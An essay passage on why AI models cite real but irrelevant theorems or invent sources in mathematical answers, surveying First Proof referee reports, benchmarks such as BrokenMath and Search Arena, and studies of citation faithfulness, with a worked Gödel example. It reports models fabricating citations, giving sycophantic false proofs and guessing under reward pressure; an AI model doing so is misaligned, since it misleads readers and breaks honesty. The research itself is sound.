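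Paul Nelson's question in representation theory called for a single object that would work for every member of a large family. Some answers constructed a different object for each member. This is an easier problem, and Nelson noted that its solution is well known. In some runs, though not all, the output included an acknowledgment that this problem was weaker, so those answers were incomplete but not misleading.

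Of these errors, a swapped problem is the most similar to a superficially relevant citation. The paper on ordinary polynomials is real, its theorem is true, its hypotheses hold, and it shares nearly all of Williams's vocabulary. But a swapped problem comes with a solution, so the reader can compare the problem that was solved with the one they asked about and look for the missing word. They can't make this comparison when the model gives only a list of theorem names.

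### The errors side by side

The table describes each error in its pure form.

| Error | Does the source exist? | Is it reported correctly? | Do its hypotheses hold? | Does it bear on the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | No | Nothing to report | Nothing to check | No, though the invented claim might if someone proved it |
| Real source credited with something it does not say | Yes | No | Depends on what the source really says | The invented claim would; the real one may not |
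| Misapplied theorem | Yes | Usually | No, or nobody has checked | Not as used |
| Unproved premise presented as standard | The answer names none | Nothing to report | Nothing to check | Yes, if it is true |
| Swapped problem | Usually, if the answer cites one | Usually | Yes, for the easier problem | Only on the easier problem |
| Superficially relevant citation | Yes | Usually | Often impossible to say, for want of a bridge | No |

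A real answer can contain more than one of these errors. The second batch included a problem about matroids, an abstract way of treating independence. At the crucial step, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote a vague paragraph that wrongly said the claim followed from standard arguments. It also cited several works that Abouzaid and colleagues call "important in the field but not relevant to this claim."

This is the closest documented example of a superficially relevant citation, but an imperfect one. The editors don't name the works in their summary, and the citations only appeared to support an unproved premise within a proof, whereas the constructed answer about arguing offered nothing but citations. OpenAI had also instructed the model in the prompt to give either a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement.

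In its solution to the same problem, another system cited two sources for a fact it needed. One proves a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that no published source contains the fact, although they think it is probably true.

A citation can be relevant even if nobody has explained how it applies. In a solution to a problem about von Neumann algebras, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a paper in place of the main technical result, with no hint of how to apply it. One referee agreed that the approach works but said that this was "by no means obvious or routine" and would take a lot of further argument. The paper did bear on the problem, but the solution left out the argument connecting them.

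### Counting the errors

The referees flagged a wrong, unsupportive or invented citation in at least a dozen of the 39 second-batch solutions. Three of those solutions still passed with minor revisions, so a bad citation doesn't always mean a bad proof. The count combines irrelevant sources with invented ones, so it can't be used to estimate how common either is.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to separate the kinds of error. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on each of three original First Proof questions. They lost one run to a usage limit, and none of the other eight produced a correct proof. The eight proofs contained 22 citations. An automatic search matched 16 to papers on arXiv, an online archive, and was inconclusive for the other six. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not confirm that any of the six was fabricated. But when one of them read the proofs by hand, all eight relied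 on at least one unsupported premise.

The figure of 16 is less reliable than it looks, because the search accepted a match if any author's surname appeared in a result. For one genuine work, the evidence it returned was a paper on gravitational waves.

They also built a tool to find the unsupported premises automatically. It searched for phrases such as "well-known", "fundamental result" and "standard argument", and found six sentences. A second model then judged whether each sentence made a substantial claim that the proof needed but did not support. It confirmed five and crashed on the sixth. All five were genuine, but they came from only four of the eight proofs.

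The tool missed the other four because their mistakes didn't include any of the telltale phrases. One proof used a real integral formula as though an extra twist in the integral made no difference, even though the question was about that twist. Two applied known results in a more general setting without checking that they still held there. The last relied on an algebraic identity that fails in three dimensions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee think that comparing each named theorem's conditions with the proof's setting would have caught three of the four.

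A superficially relevant citation could pass both of their checks. The citation search would confirm that the theorem exists. The judge's instructions were to clear a sentence if it came with a citation, and they did not require checking whether the citation was relevant.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee acknowledge that eight proofs on three questions is a tiny sample, that one person did the manual check, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash was not a leading model even when they tested it. They also say that First Proof documents fabrication as the dominant error in stronger models, but the post-mortems contain no counts, so they can't show that any error was dominant.

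Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) report counts for a stronger model in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They gave models 245 proof problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level and used an automatic checker, trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, to identify failed proofs. They then sorted two models' failures by type. The table shows the types closest to the errors discussed here.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 at its highest setting (94 failures) | Intern-S2-Preview-35B (177 failures) |
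|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 13 | 41 |
| Misread problem | 14 | 12 |
| Unjustified assumption | 10 | 16 |
| Misapplied theorem | 2 | 1 |

The stronger model made far fewer unjustified leaps but misread the problem about as often. Its most common failure, with 27 cases, was to set out to prove the wrong thing, for example by trying to refute a true statement. Misapplied theorems were rare for both models.

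Kong and colleagues use "citation error" to mean that a model pointed to the wrong step of its own proof. They also told models to cite only theorems famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, and warned that citing anything more obscure would earn a zero. Their benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about citations of research papers.

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), the team behind QED, a system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them, worried mainly about citations of research papers. *QED* reports that without a dedicated check, "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty, but it gives no number. The faults it describes include web addresses that lead nowhere, made-up theorem statements, and real papers that don't contain the claim.

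In QED, an agent checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the statement appears where the proof says it does, with the same wording, and that the proof applies the result correctly, with all its conditions met. In a small trial on two probability problems, the team removed parts of the system to see what went wrong. Without the required citation format, one proof misstated a theorem, which made its use of the theorem invalid. Without the independent check, another relied on a theorem found only in unpublished notes, much as ChatGPT had relied on Hairer's.

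With everything in place, the checking agents running on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17, an impressive record for proofs. But the fifth part of the check would have nothing to check in the chatbot's sentence about Banach's theorem, because the sentence doesn't apply the theorem to anything.

### From invented sources to misused ones

As models improve and gain web search, one might expect them to cite fewer invented sources and more real but unhelpful ones, because a search can easily confirm that a paper exists, but finding out whether it helps requires reading it. The available evidence is consistent with this expectation but does not really test it.

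Fabrication seems to be falling. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models without web search to supply it. The researchers couldn't find the paper named in 55.4% of responses across all 26 models, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but declined to answer about half the time.

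When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, it had usually kept the first author and invented the rest. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages, so a model that stopped inventing papers and started citing real but irrelevant ones would score better on their measure.

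Other researchers do test support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks that scored whether each cited web page backed up the claim attached to it, with results from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But these scores don't measure whether the claim bears on the question. A textbook page on Banach's theorem fully supports the chatbot's summary of the theorem, and an answer made up entirely of such summaries could score 100%.

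The two First Proof rounds offer a loose comparison. In February, a model made up a whole paper. In June, none of the editors' summaries mentions an invented paper, but several describe real sources that don't contain the claimed result, and two describe irrelevant sources. Abouzaid and colleagues saw "a lot of failures" with citations even though the harnesses tried to check them. This pattern is consistent with a shift from invented to misused sources, but it could also come from changes in the problems, models and markers between rounds, or from the editors summarising faults rather than listing them all.

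For some proofs, formal checking has since removed most of these errors. AI companies now release results in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. A proof that passes can't rest on an invented lemma or on a theorem whose hypotheses fail, but it can still prove the wrong statement. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released a Lean proof in September 2026 about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Critics disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. These errors still occur in proofs written in ordinary language, and a checking agent from Liu's group found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

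### Proofs and open-ended answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from proofs, where a citation is supposed to support a particular step. A referee can check which step that is, and if there is none, the author can delete the citation without weakening the proof. The second-batch organisers told referees to rate a correct, comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. Citations that supported no step therefore had little effect on the ratings of good proofs, and some may have gone unrecorded. In an answer to "what explains X?", the citations may be the only support.

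The low number of misapplied theorems in AdvancedMathBench is also hard to extend to superficially relevant citations. It covers the kind of famous theorem that appeared in the chatbot's answer about arguing, and it suggests that GPT-5.5 seldom uses such a theorem where its conditions fail. It doesn't measure how often the model would mention one for no good reason when it has nothing to prove.

A few of the First Proof problems were open-ended, including one by Tammy Kolda in the first round, who asked how to solve a large system of equations more efficiently. The best model answer was correct, and she thought it was better than her own. Its fault was a missing citation, because she searched and found an earlier paper that contained the main idea.

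In the second batch, Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer asked for a combinatorial interpretation of some coefficients, a description of things those numbers count. This resembles the requests for "a good formula for X" that Pixton found models had trouble with. Three of the four systems gave correct interpretations, though the referees found them contrived or slightly unnatural. The fourth offered only a strategy that might lead to one. Most complaints about citations were that they were missing or in the wrong place, and nobody reported a series of famous theorems.

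Two problems are a small sample, and in both the answer can be checked. Kolda could count the operations a proposed method needs, and Corteel and Lentfer could check whether a proposed interpretation gives the right numbers. Someone who asks when people who argue will come to agree has no such check.

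## Why models produce them and readers accept them

No published experiment appears to show why a model would cite Banach's theorem in reply to a question about people arguing. Research on related behaviour suggests four possible causes, and more than one may apply. A model may name theorems that often appear near the question's words in its training text. Training may reward models for offering something even when they have nothing useful to offer. It may also reward answers that people like, and people may like answers with many citations. A model may also attach a citation by a process that is partly separate from the one that works out its answer.

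### Words that call up names

In mathematical writing, "converge" often appears near "fixed point", and "fixed point" near "Banach". A model that has learned these patterns is more likely to mention Banach's fixed-point theorem when asked about opinions that converge, whether or not the theorem helps answer the question.

A crude measure of similarity shows how this can go wrong. It is the number of distinct important words that two texts share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of such words in each text. Computer scientists call it *cosine similarity* because it is the cosine of the angle between two arrows that represent the texts. It is 1 if the texts have the same important words and 0 if they share none.

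With "converge" added from the paraphrase, the question about arguing gives the word set {people, argue, long, converge, agree}. A description of Banach's theorem might give {map, iterate, converge, fixed, point}. Each set has five words, and they share only "converge", so their similarity is 1/√(5 × 5) = 1/5.

The words {stochastic, matrix, power, positive, column} describe the condition for consensus among people who average their opinions. A stochastic matrix is a grid of numbers, none negative, in which every row adds up to 1. The weights that Ruth and Sam used for averaging form such a grid, with one row for each person. Its second power gives the weights after two rounds, its third power after three, and so on. The condition is that some power has a column in which every number is positive, which means one person's starting opinion has reached everyone.

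That description shares no words with the question, so its similarity is 0. A search by shared words would rank Banach's theorem, which barely helps, above a theorem that fully answers the question for people who average.

Instead of counting shared words like this, language models represent words and passages as *embeddings*, long lists of numbers learned from how people use language. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so "reach a consensus" can be close to "come to agree". If the training text contains enough discussion of trust and opinion alongside stochastic matrices, embeddings could connect the useful theorem to the question too. But similarity of meaning is still a form of topical overlap, and a theorem can score high on it even if its hypotheses don't fit the question.

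Embeddings help people find theorems. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, had a language model write a short plain-English description of each theorem in a collection drawn nearly all from arXiv. Their search engine compares the embedding of a query with the embeddings of these descriptions. To test it, three mathematicians wrote 111 queries for theorems they remembered, without seeing the descriptions.

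The search engine returned the right theorem among its first 20 results for 45.0% of the queries, compared with 27.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19.8% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. With a smaller embedding model, it succeeded on 25.2% of queries when it used plain-English descriptions of the theorems and 9.0% when it used their original notation.

Neither chatbot was designed for this task, and both have since been superseded. The bigger limitation here is that each query described a theorem its writer already had in mind. Someone who asks when people come to agree doesn't know which theorem to describe. A search engine that found all 111 theorems could still return Banach's theorem for that question, even though it doesn't bear on it.

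Search by meaning also depends on having enough text to compare. *TheoremGraph* (2026) reports a test on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where a score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Theorems scored 0.477, but two kinds of entry that often have little description beyond a name, such as "Lattice" or "Functor", scored 0.222 and 0.253. A famous theorem such as Banach's may have an advantage because textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedias have described it many times in different words, so a question is more likely to resemble one of the descriptions.

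More direct evidence suggests that current models give too much weight to a shared phrase. A "Spanish plume" is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A published review had sorted 102 articles containing the phrase into 18 that dealt with the pattern substantially and 84 that only mentioned it in passing. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave all 102 articles to three AI tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5, and asked them to sort the articles the same way. All three tools recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

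The line between substantial and passing use of the phrase is partly a matter of judgement, and Schultz had led the review that drew it. The tools were also given the articles to judge, whereas a chatbot usually recalls theorems from memory. Still, the full text of each article was enough to show how little use it made of the phrase.

Models may also respond to wording in ways that experts don't. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models could cite only a limited number of papers from a set of real ones, with the usual signs of prestige hidden. Models from different companies tended to favour the same papers, and their choices could be predicted from the text alone. The experiment did not detect this shared preference in experts who saw the same papers. But it covered only one topic, and a preference based on titles and abstracts isn't necessarily superficial,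 because they describe a paper's content as well as supplying its vocabulary.

### Pressure to answer

Association explains why Banach's name might come up, but not why the model would give it instead of admitting that it has no useful theorem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in exams. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

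Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model in advance that it will lose points for mistakes. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9 points on average. That is better than the zero for "I don't know" only if *p* is above 0.9.

This would discourage false answers, but not irrelevant true ones. For open-ended requests, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, so a list of accurately summarised theorems would pass even if none were relevant. A penalty for falsehoods might encourage irrelevant truths, because they are a safe way to fill an answer. The paper's mathematics also allows a broader standard, in which any set of plausible responses can count as errors. A grader could therefore count responses that cite irrelevant theorems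 as errors, but would first have to work out which theorems were irrelevant.

The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and "I don't know" can earn partial credit. But Kalai and colleagues think such a reply may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues' account of the earlier stage of training helps explain why a model under pressure might cite a real theorem. At that stage the model only learns to imitate text, and it has little chance of learning an arbitrary fact that it saw once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked one model for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Famous theorems such as Banach's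 appear many times in the training text, so a model that has to cite something can name one correctly, but it might have to invent an obscure lemma.

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), Tsvi writes that most people asked about a mildly specialised topic will say they don't know, unless they have a special reason to look knowledgeable. Tsvi found that models admit this much less often, at least in reproductive biology, and often give "vague-but-deceptively-satiating" summaries. Abram Demski, Tsvi's opponent in a dialogue on short timelines, thinks training incentives explain models' mathematical errors.

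The wording of a request can add to the pressure. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to believe. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) measures it in mathematics by turning problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements and asking models to prove them. One original problem asked for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, meaning a solution that is not on the number line. The altered version asked for a proof that it has none.

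The benchmark contains 501 such problems. GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, but it gave a false proof instead of identifying the flaw 28.5% of the time. The rate was 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Some of this could be incompetence, but Qwen3-4B, a small model that went along with 55.5% of the false statements, disproved the vast majority of them when asked to. Petrov and colleagues take this as evidence that the user's framing influences the answer. It is good evidence, though asking for a disproof also strongly hints that the statement is false. Difficulty mattered too. Among the problems that called for proofs, GPT-5 went along with 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't.

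Asking a model to prove P presupposes that P is true, and asking "Which theorem explains why people come to agree?" presupposes that some theorem does. A model that rarely challenges such assumptions would supply a theorem. This is an extrapolation from BrokenMath, which did not include the models of late 2026, and giving a false proof is a different failure from citing a true but irrelevant theorem.

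### What people reward

Developers also train models on human judgements. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer answers with many citations, a model could learn to add citations without learning when they help.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. Visitors to a website asked questions, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred. They cast more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks.

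For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited web page supported the claim next to it. They estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so the voters favoured both almost equally. Some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the claim. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

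Here "irrelevant" means that a page doesn't support the claim next to it, whatever the user's question was. The study is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, so answers with many citations might have been better in other ways. Even if voters like citations, they care about other things too. Length had a stronger association with winning than the number of citations did, and reasoning models generally did better than others despite citing fewer sources than similar models.

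Other groups have found different preferences. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that answers with more citations consistently got higher scores, even when they discussed the references only briefly, while more selective answers often did worse. But *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found that the number of citations affected votes less than in Search Arena. Its users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text.

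A later analysis, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that in two collections of judgements about research questions, people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. In at least one of the collections, they also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

People who ask research questions may read citations more carefully than visitors to a general website do. If so, the effect on a model would depend on whose judgements its developers used. None of these studies tested theorem names, which might impress people more or less than links do.

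### Attaching a citation to an answer

A theorem cited in an answer may not have helped to produce the answer, though readers will probably assume that it did. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model relied on the source. If a model remembers a fact and then cites a page that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

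Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages of text and asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

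The copied words led the model to cite the passage containing them between 9.1% and 14.8% of the time on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% of the time on a fourth set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These were no more faithful, which isn't surprising, since a right answer earns the same reward whichever passage the model cites.

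Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they didn't measure how often a model would cite the altered passage without the copied words. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, models cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time, but in every answer they had already cited the same passage elsewhere. A figure like 57% is therefore hard to interpret without a control.

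In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite a document. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Using a technique called activation patching, they then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether this made it more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence without one.

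Many components throughout the model contributed to the decision to cite. One important signal came from the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activity at that word from one run to the other could restore or prevent a citation. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect it to be if citing depended on having used the document.

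The researchers could also change the citations without changing most answers. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. When they weakened a similar set of components, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared and accuracy fell slightly. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can produce citations by a process that runs alongside the one that produces its answers and relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

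The two processes may not be completely separate. On harder questions with several documents, amplifying the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests that they affect more than citations. Van Dort and Heuss didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't measure the overlap. They also studied only one small model.

These experiments all concern documents given to a model. If something similar happens with theorems it remembers, a model could work out a sensible answer about trust and conversation, then add Banach's name because both the answer and the theorem involve convergence. Such a citation might still be relevant by luck. A model could also rely on a theorem that doesn't bear on the question, in which case the citation would be faithful to the model's reasoning but useless to the reader.

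### Telling the causes apart

The four causes predict different things, so experiments could help to separate them. The table gives one for each.

| Cause | Experiment | Result that would count against the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Ask the same question in words that rarely appear near the theorem's name | The model cites the theorem just as often |
| Pressure to answer | Tell the model that "I know of no theorem that helps" is a welcome answer | The model cites as many irrelevant theorems as before |
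| Human preference | Compare versions of a model from before and after training on people's judgements | The earlier version cites as many irrelevant theorems |
| Citing separately from using | Stop the model from using the theorem while it works out its answer | The rest of the answer changes substantially |

Each of these experiments has complications. A model may connect the reworded question with the same theorems through its meaning, so the first experiment could count against association between particular words but not against association between topics. A single sentence of permission may not undo the effects of long training. A version of a model not trained on human judgements may not answer questions in a comparable way.

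Khan and Bhuyan's control is a useful precaution here too, because a model can cite different theorems each time someone asks the same question. A researcher should first measure how much its answers vary when nothing has changed.

### Why readers are taken in

Irrelevant theorems would do little harm if readers ignored them. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether people ignore irrelevant mathematics. In the study, 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports judged the quality of the research in two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. One of the two abstracts had an extra sentence, taken from an unrelated paper, about a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", with an equation that made no sense there.

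Participants tended to give the research a higher rating when its abstract included the meaningless mathematics. Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. (Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) puts medical graduates among those who were impressed, which contradicts the paper's own abstract.)

Training in a technical subject may help people notice that an equation is irrelevant, although people who choose such subjects may differ in other ways. An irrelevant theorem is probably harder to spot than Eriksson's equation, which was unrelated to the topic of the abstracts. The readers best able to dismiss the citation of Banach's theorem are also the least likely to rely on a chatbot for it.

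Psychologists have found a similar effect with neuroscience. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena and asked them to rate explanations of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while bad ones merely restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included neuroscience that added nothing. They ran three experiments with different groups, including one with 81 novices, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

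*Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises this research and later work by Weisberg's group. Irrelevant neuroscience led non-experts to rate explanations higher, especially bad ones. Experts thought it made good explanations worse. When people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had the effect, even without technical language.

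The chatbot's answer about arguing has something in common with a bad explanation that mentions the brain. Saying that a process "settles on a single point" when each round brings positions closer together is nearly the same as saying that people agree when their opinions converge, but Banach's name makes it sound like a discovery.

Attempts to replicate the research on neuroscience have had mixed results. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that most attempts to reproduce two well-known findings, one about irrelevant explanations and one about brain images, had failed. Many of the failures concern the images. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce a well-known result about them. The effect of irrelevant text has a better record because Weisberg's group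 found it again. However, a replication by the original group is weaker evidence than one by independent researchers.

Scurich and Shniderman's experiments suggest that prior beliefs affect how people judge evidence. Participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They rated the study as sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and rated the same study poorly when it didn't. By analogy, someone who already thinks that debate brings people together may be more willing to accept that Banach proved it.

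Neuroscience may not be the only feature that makes explanations more popular without making them better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists others. People prefer longer explanations and those that add an empty label for the thing being explained. A theorem's name can serve as such a label, and including three theorems with a sentence on each also makes an answer longer.

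### Taking text for testimony

Readers who can't judge a theorem for themselves may rely on whoever mentioned it. Tsvi argues that this is a mistake when the text comes from a language model. When people assert something, they imply that they have good reasons to believe it, that they will answer questions about it, and that it is "relevant in our current shared context". If they are wrong, others will trust them less. Tsvi calls this testimony, and thinks that text from models, as of 2025, had no comparable thinking or commitment behind it. People should therefore not publish such text as though someone had written it, and readers should be wary of treating it that way.

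If a mathematician mentions Banach's theorem in reply to the question about arguing, the listener learns that somebody who understands the theorem thinks it helps, which is some evidence that it does. A chatbot can write the same sentence, but its mention of the theorem is weaker evidence if it results from a shared word or a tendency to always offer an answer.

People sometimes cite this way too. Tsvi compares sharing a model's text to skimming abstracts until one sounds roughly consistent with what you want to say, then citing that paper, and writes, "It's contentless, except for the anti-content of trying to appear contentful."

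A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* gives the main reply, which is that this depends on the type of text. Most writing contains claims about the world, and the commenter cares much more about whether they are accurate than about whether a human-like mind produced them. If a future model wrote a proof that passed a check in Lean and reliably translated it into ordinary language, the commenter would probably want to read it. On this view, the only problem with current models is that they aren't good enough yet.

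Tsvi largely agreed but thought the reply left out important cases, including hard-to-verify claims that people stake their reputations on. Another commenter said the advice should simply be not to cite dubious sources, whether people or models, without checking them.

The reply works well for the chatbot's summary of Banach's theorem. The summary is equally true whoever wrote it, and a reader can check it by looking up the theorem. The reply works less well for the suggestion that the theorem helps with the question, because a reader who doesn't know the theorem can't easily check that. But if a model had a long record of suggesting useful theorems, readers would have a reason to trust its next suggestion, whatever is going on inside the model.

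Tsvi also writes that a model's text "is not open to inquiry". This is too strong for a conversation with a chatbot, since anyone can ask it what the points are when it applies Banach's theorem, and it will reply. The claim is more accurate in the case that worries Tsvi most, where someone passes on a model's text as their own. If a colleague emails the answer about arguing, the recipient can only ask the colleague, who may never have heard of Banach.

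## How to test whether a cited result bears

In another constructed example, someone asks a chatbot, "Can an organisation fully understand itself?" and gets this answer:

> Probably not. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and an organisation that studies itself faces the same kind of limit. Its researchers are part of what they study, so every report they write gives them something new to report on.

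People were drawing conclusions like this from the theorem long before chatbots existed. Some have taken it to imply "that you'll never entirely understand yourself", according to a passage on AMSER, an online library of teaching materials. In *Gödel on the net*, the logician Torkel Franzén found people invoking it in internet groups about politics, religion and hip-hop as often as in groups about logic, sometimes "just to whack people over the head with it". He thought most of these uses ranged from slightly inaccurate to nonsensical.

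Franzén also wrote a book on the subject for general readers, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). The philosopher Richard Zach says it discusses which informal consequences people can draw from Gödel's theorems and especially which they cannot. Another reviewer, Don Vestal (2005), noted that almost a third of the book introduces the theorems. That seems sensible, since a misuse is often easy to see once someone has stated the theorem properly.

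To test the chatbot's citation, a reader can state the theorem in full, write down what each of its terms stands for in the organisation, check whether each hypothesis holds, and then say what answer follows from the theorem that did not follow without it.

### State the theorem in full

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the details that the chatbot's summary leaves out. The theorem is about a system F and has four hypotheses.

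1. F is a formal system. It has axioms and rules of inference, and a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules.
2. F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
3. F contains enough arithmetic, or can translate it into its own terms. The standard proofs need addition, multiplication and a limited form of induction, the principle that if something is true of 0, and true of the next number whenever it is true of one, then it is true of every whole number.
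4. The sentence in F that expresses F's consistency, called Cons(F), uses a suitable definition of "provable in F".

The conclusion is that F does not prove Cons(F).

The theorem fails without the fourth hypothesis. J. Barkley Rosser devised a definition of provability that counts a proof only if no proof of the opposite statement comes before it in a numbered list of all proofs. If F is consistent, the same statements are provable under this definition as under the ordinary one. But if Cons(F) uses Rosser's definition, F can prove it.

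The theorem's proof uses a sentence G, constructed by Gödel, that is true if and only if F does not prove it. His first incompleteness theorem implies that if F is consistent, F doesn't prove G. F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce that reasoning, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F is consistent, it therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

A model's summary of a paper is a poor source for this step. Pixton considers reading such summaries one of the most dangerous things a mathematician can do with a model, because the reader misses critical hypotheses. He would rather skim the paper's introduction.

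### Write out the bridge

The chatbot didn't say what in an organisation corresponds to a formal system. The written policies are one reasonable candidate.

| In the theorem | In the organisation |
|---|---|
| Axioms | Written policies |
| Rules of inference | Procedures for applying the policies |
| A proof in F | A conclusion that staff can reach from the policies by following the procedures |
| F is consistent | The policies never lead to contradictory conclusions |
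| F does not prove Cons(F) | Staff cannot show, from the policies alone, that the policies never conflict |

The last row of the table fails to connect the cited result to the question. The question was about understanding, but that row is about conflicting policies. The chatbot's answer uses the phrase "the same kind of limit" in place of an argument linking the two.

Proving its own consistency would be a strange way for a system to understand itself. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so the systems that contradict themselves would be the ones that counted as understanding themselves.

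An organisation could also understand itself without such a proof. The theorem limits what F can prove, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it doesn't rule out a conclusive argument for F's consistency by other means. Mathematicians have such arguments for many theories. Similarly, staff can check whether their policies conflict using methods that aren't in the policies, such as asking a lawyer to read them.

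The encyclopedia gives an example of how little a formal correspondence can preserve. Logicians can translate a simple theory of ancestors into arithmetic, and the translation preserves formal properties such as consistency, but it "does not mean that grandmothers and such are really numbers." A translation between policies and axioms might likewise preserve consistency, but it can't preserve understanding, because understanding isn't a property of F.

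### Check each hypothesis

Most of the hypotheses fail too. No mechanical procedure decides whether a policy such as "treat visitors with respect" permits a particular remark, and much of what staff rely on is not written down.

Policies also conflict. The travel policy might require a receipt for any meal over £20 while the expenses policy says that meals under £50 need none. In an ordinary formal system, a contradiction proves every statement, so the conflicting rules for a £30 meal could be used to justify any decision. Organisations don't reason that way, which is another sign that they aren't formal systems.

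The payroll department adds and multiplies particular numbers, but the theorem applies only to systems that can prove general statements about all whole numbers. A system that can't do this doesn't qualify, however large or complicated it is. Alfred Tarski showed that the standard theory of addition and multiplication for the real numbers is complete, and so is his version of Euclidean geometry. The AMSER passage is therefore wrong to describe logical systems "of any complexity" as incomplete by definition.

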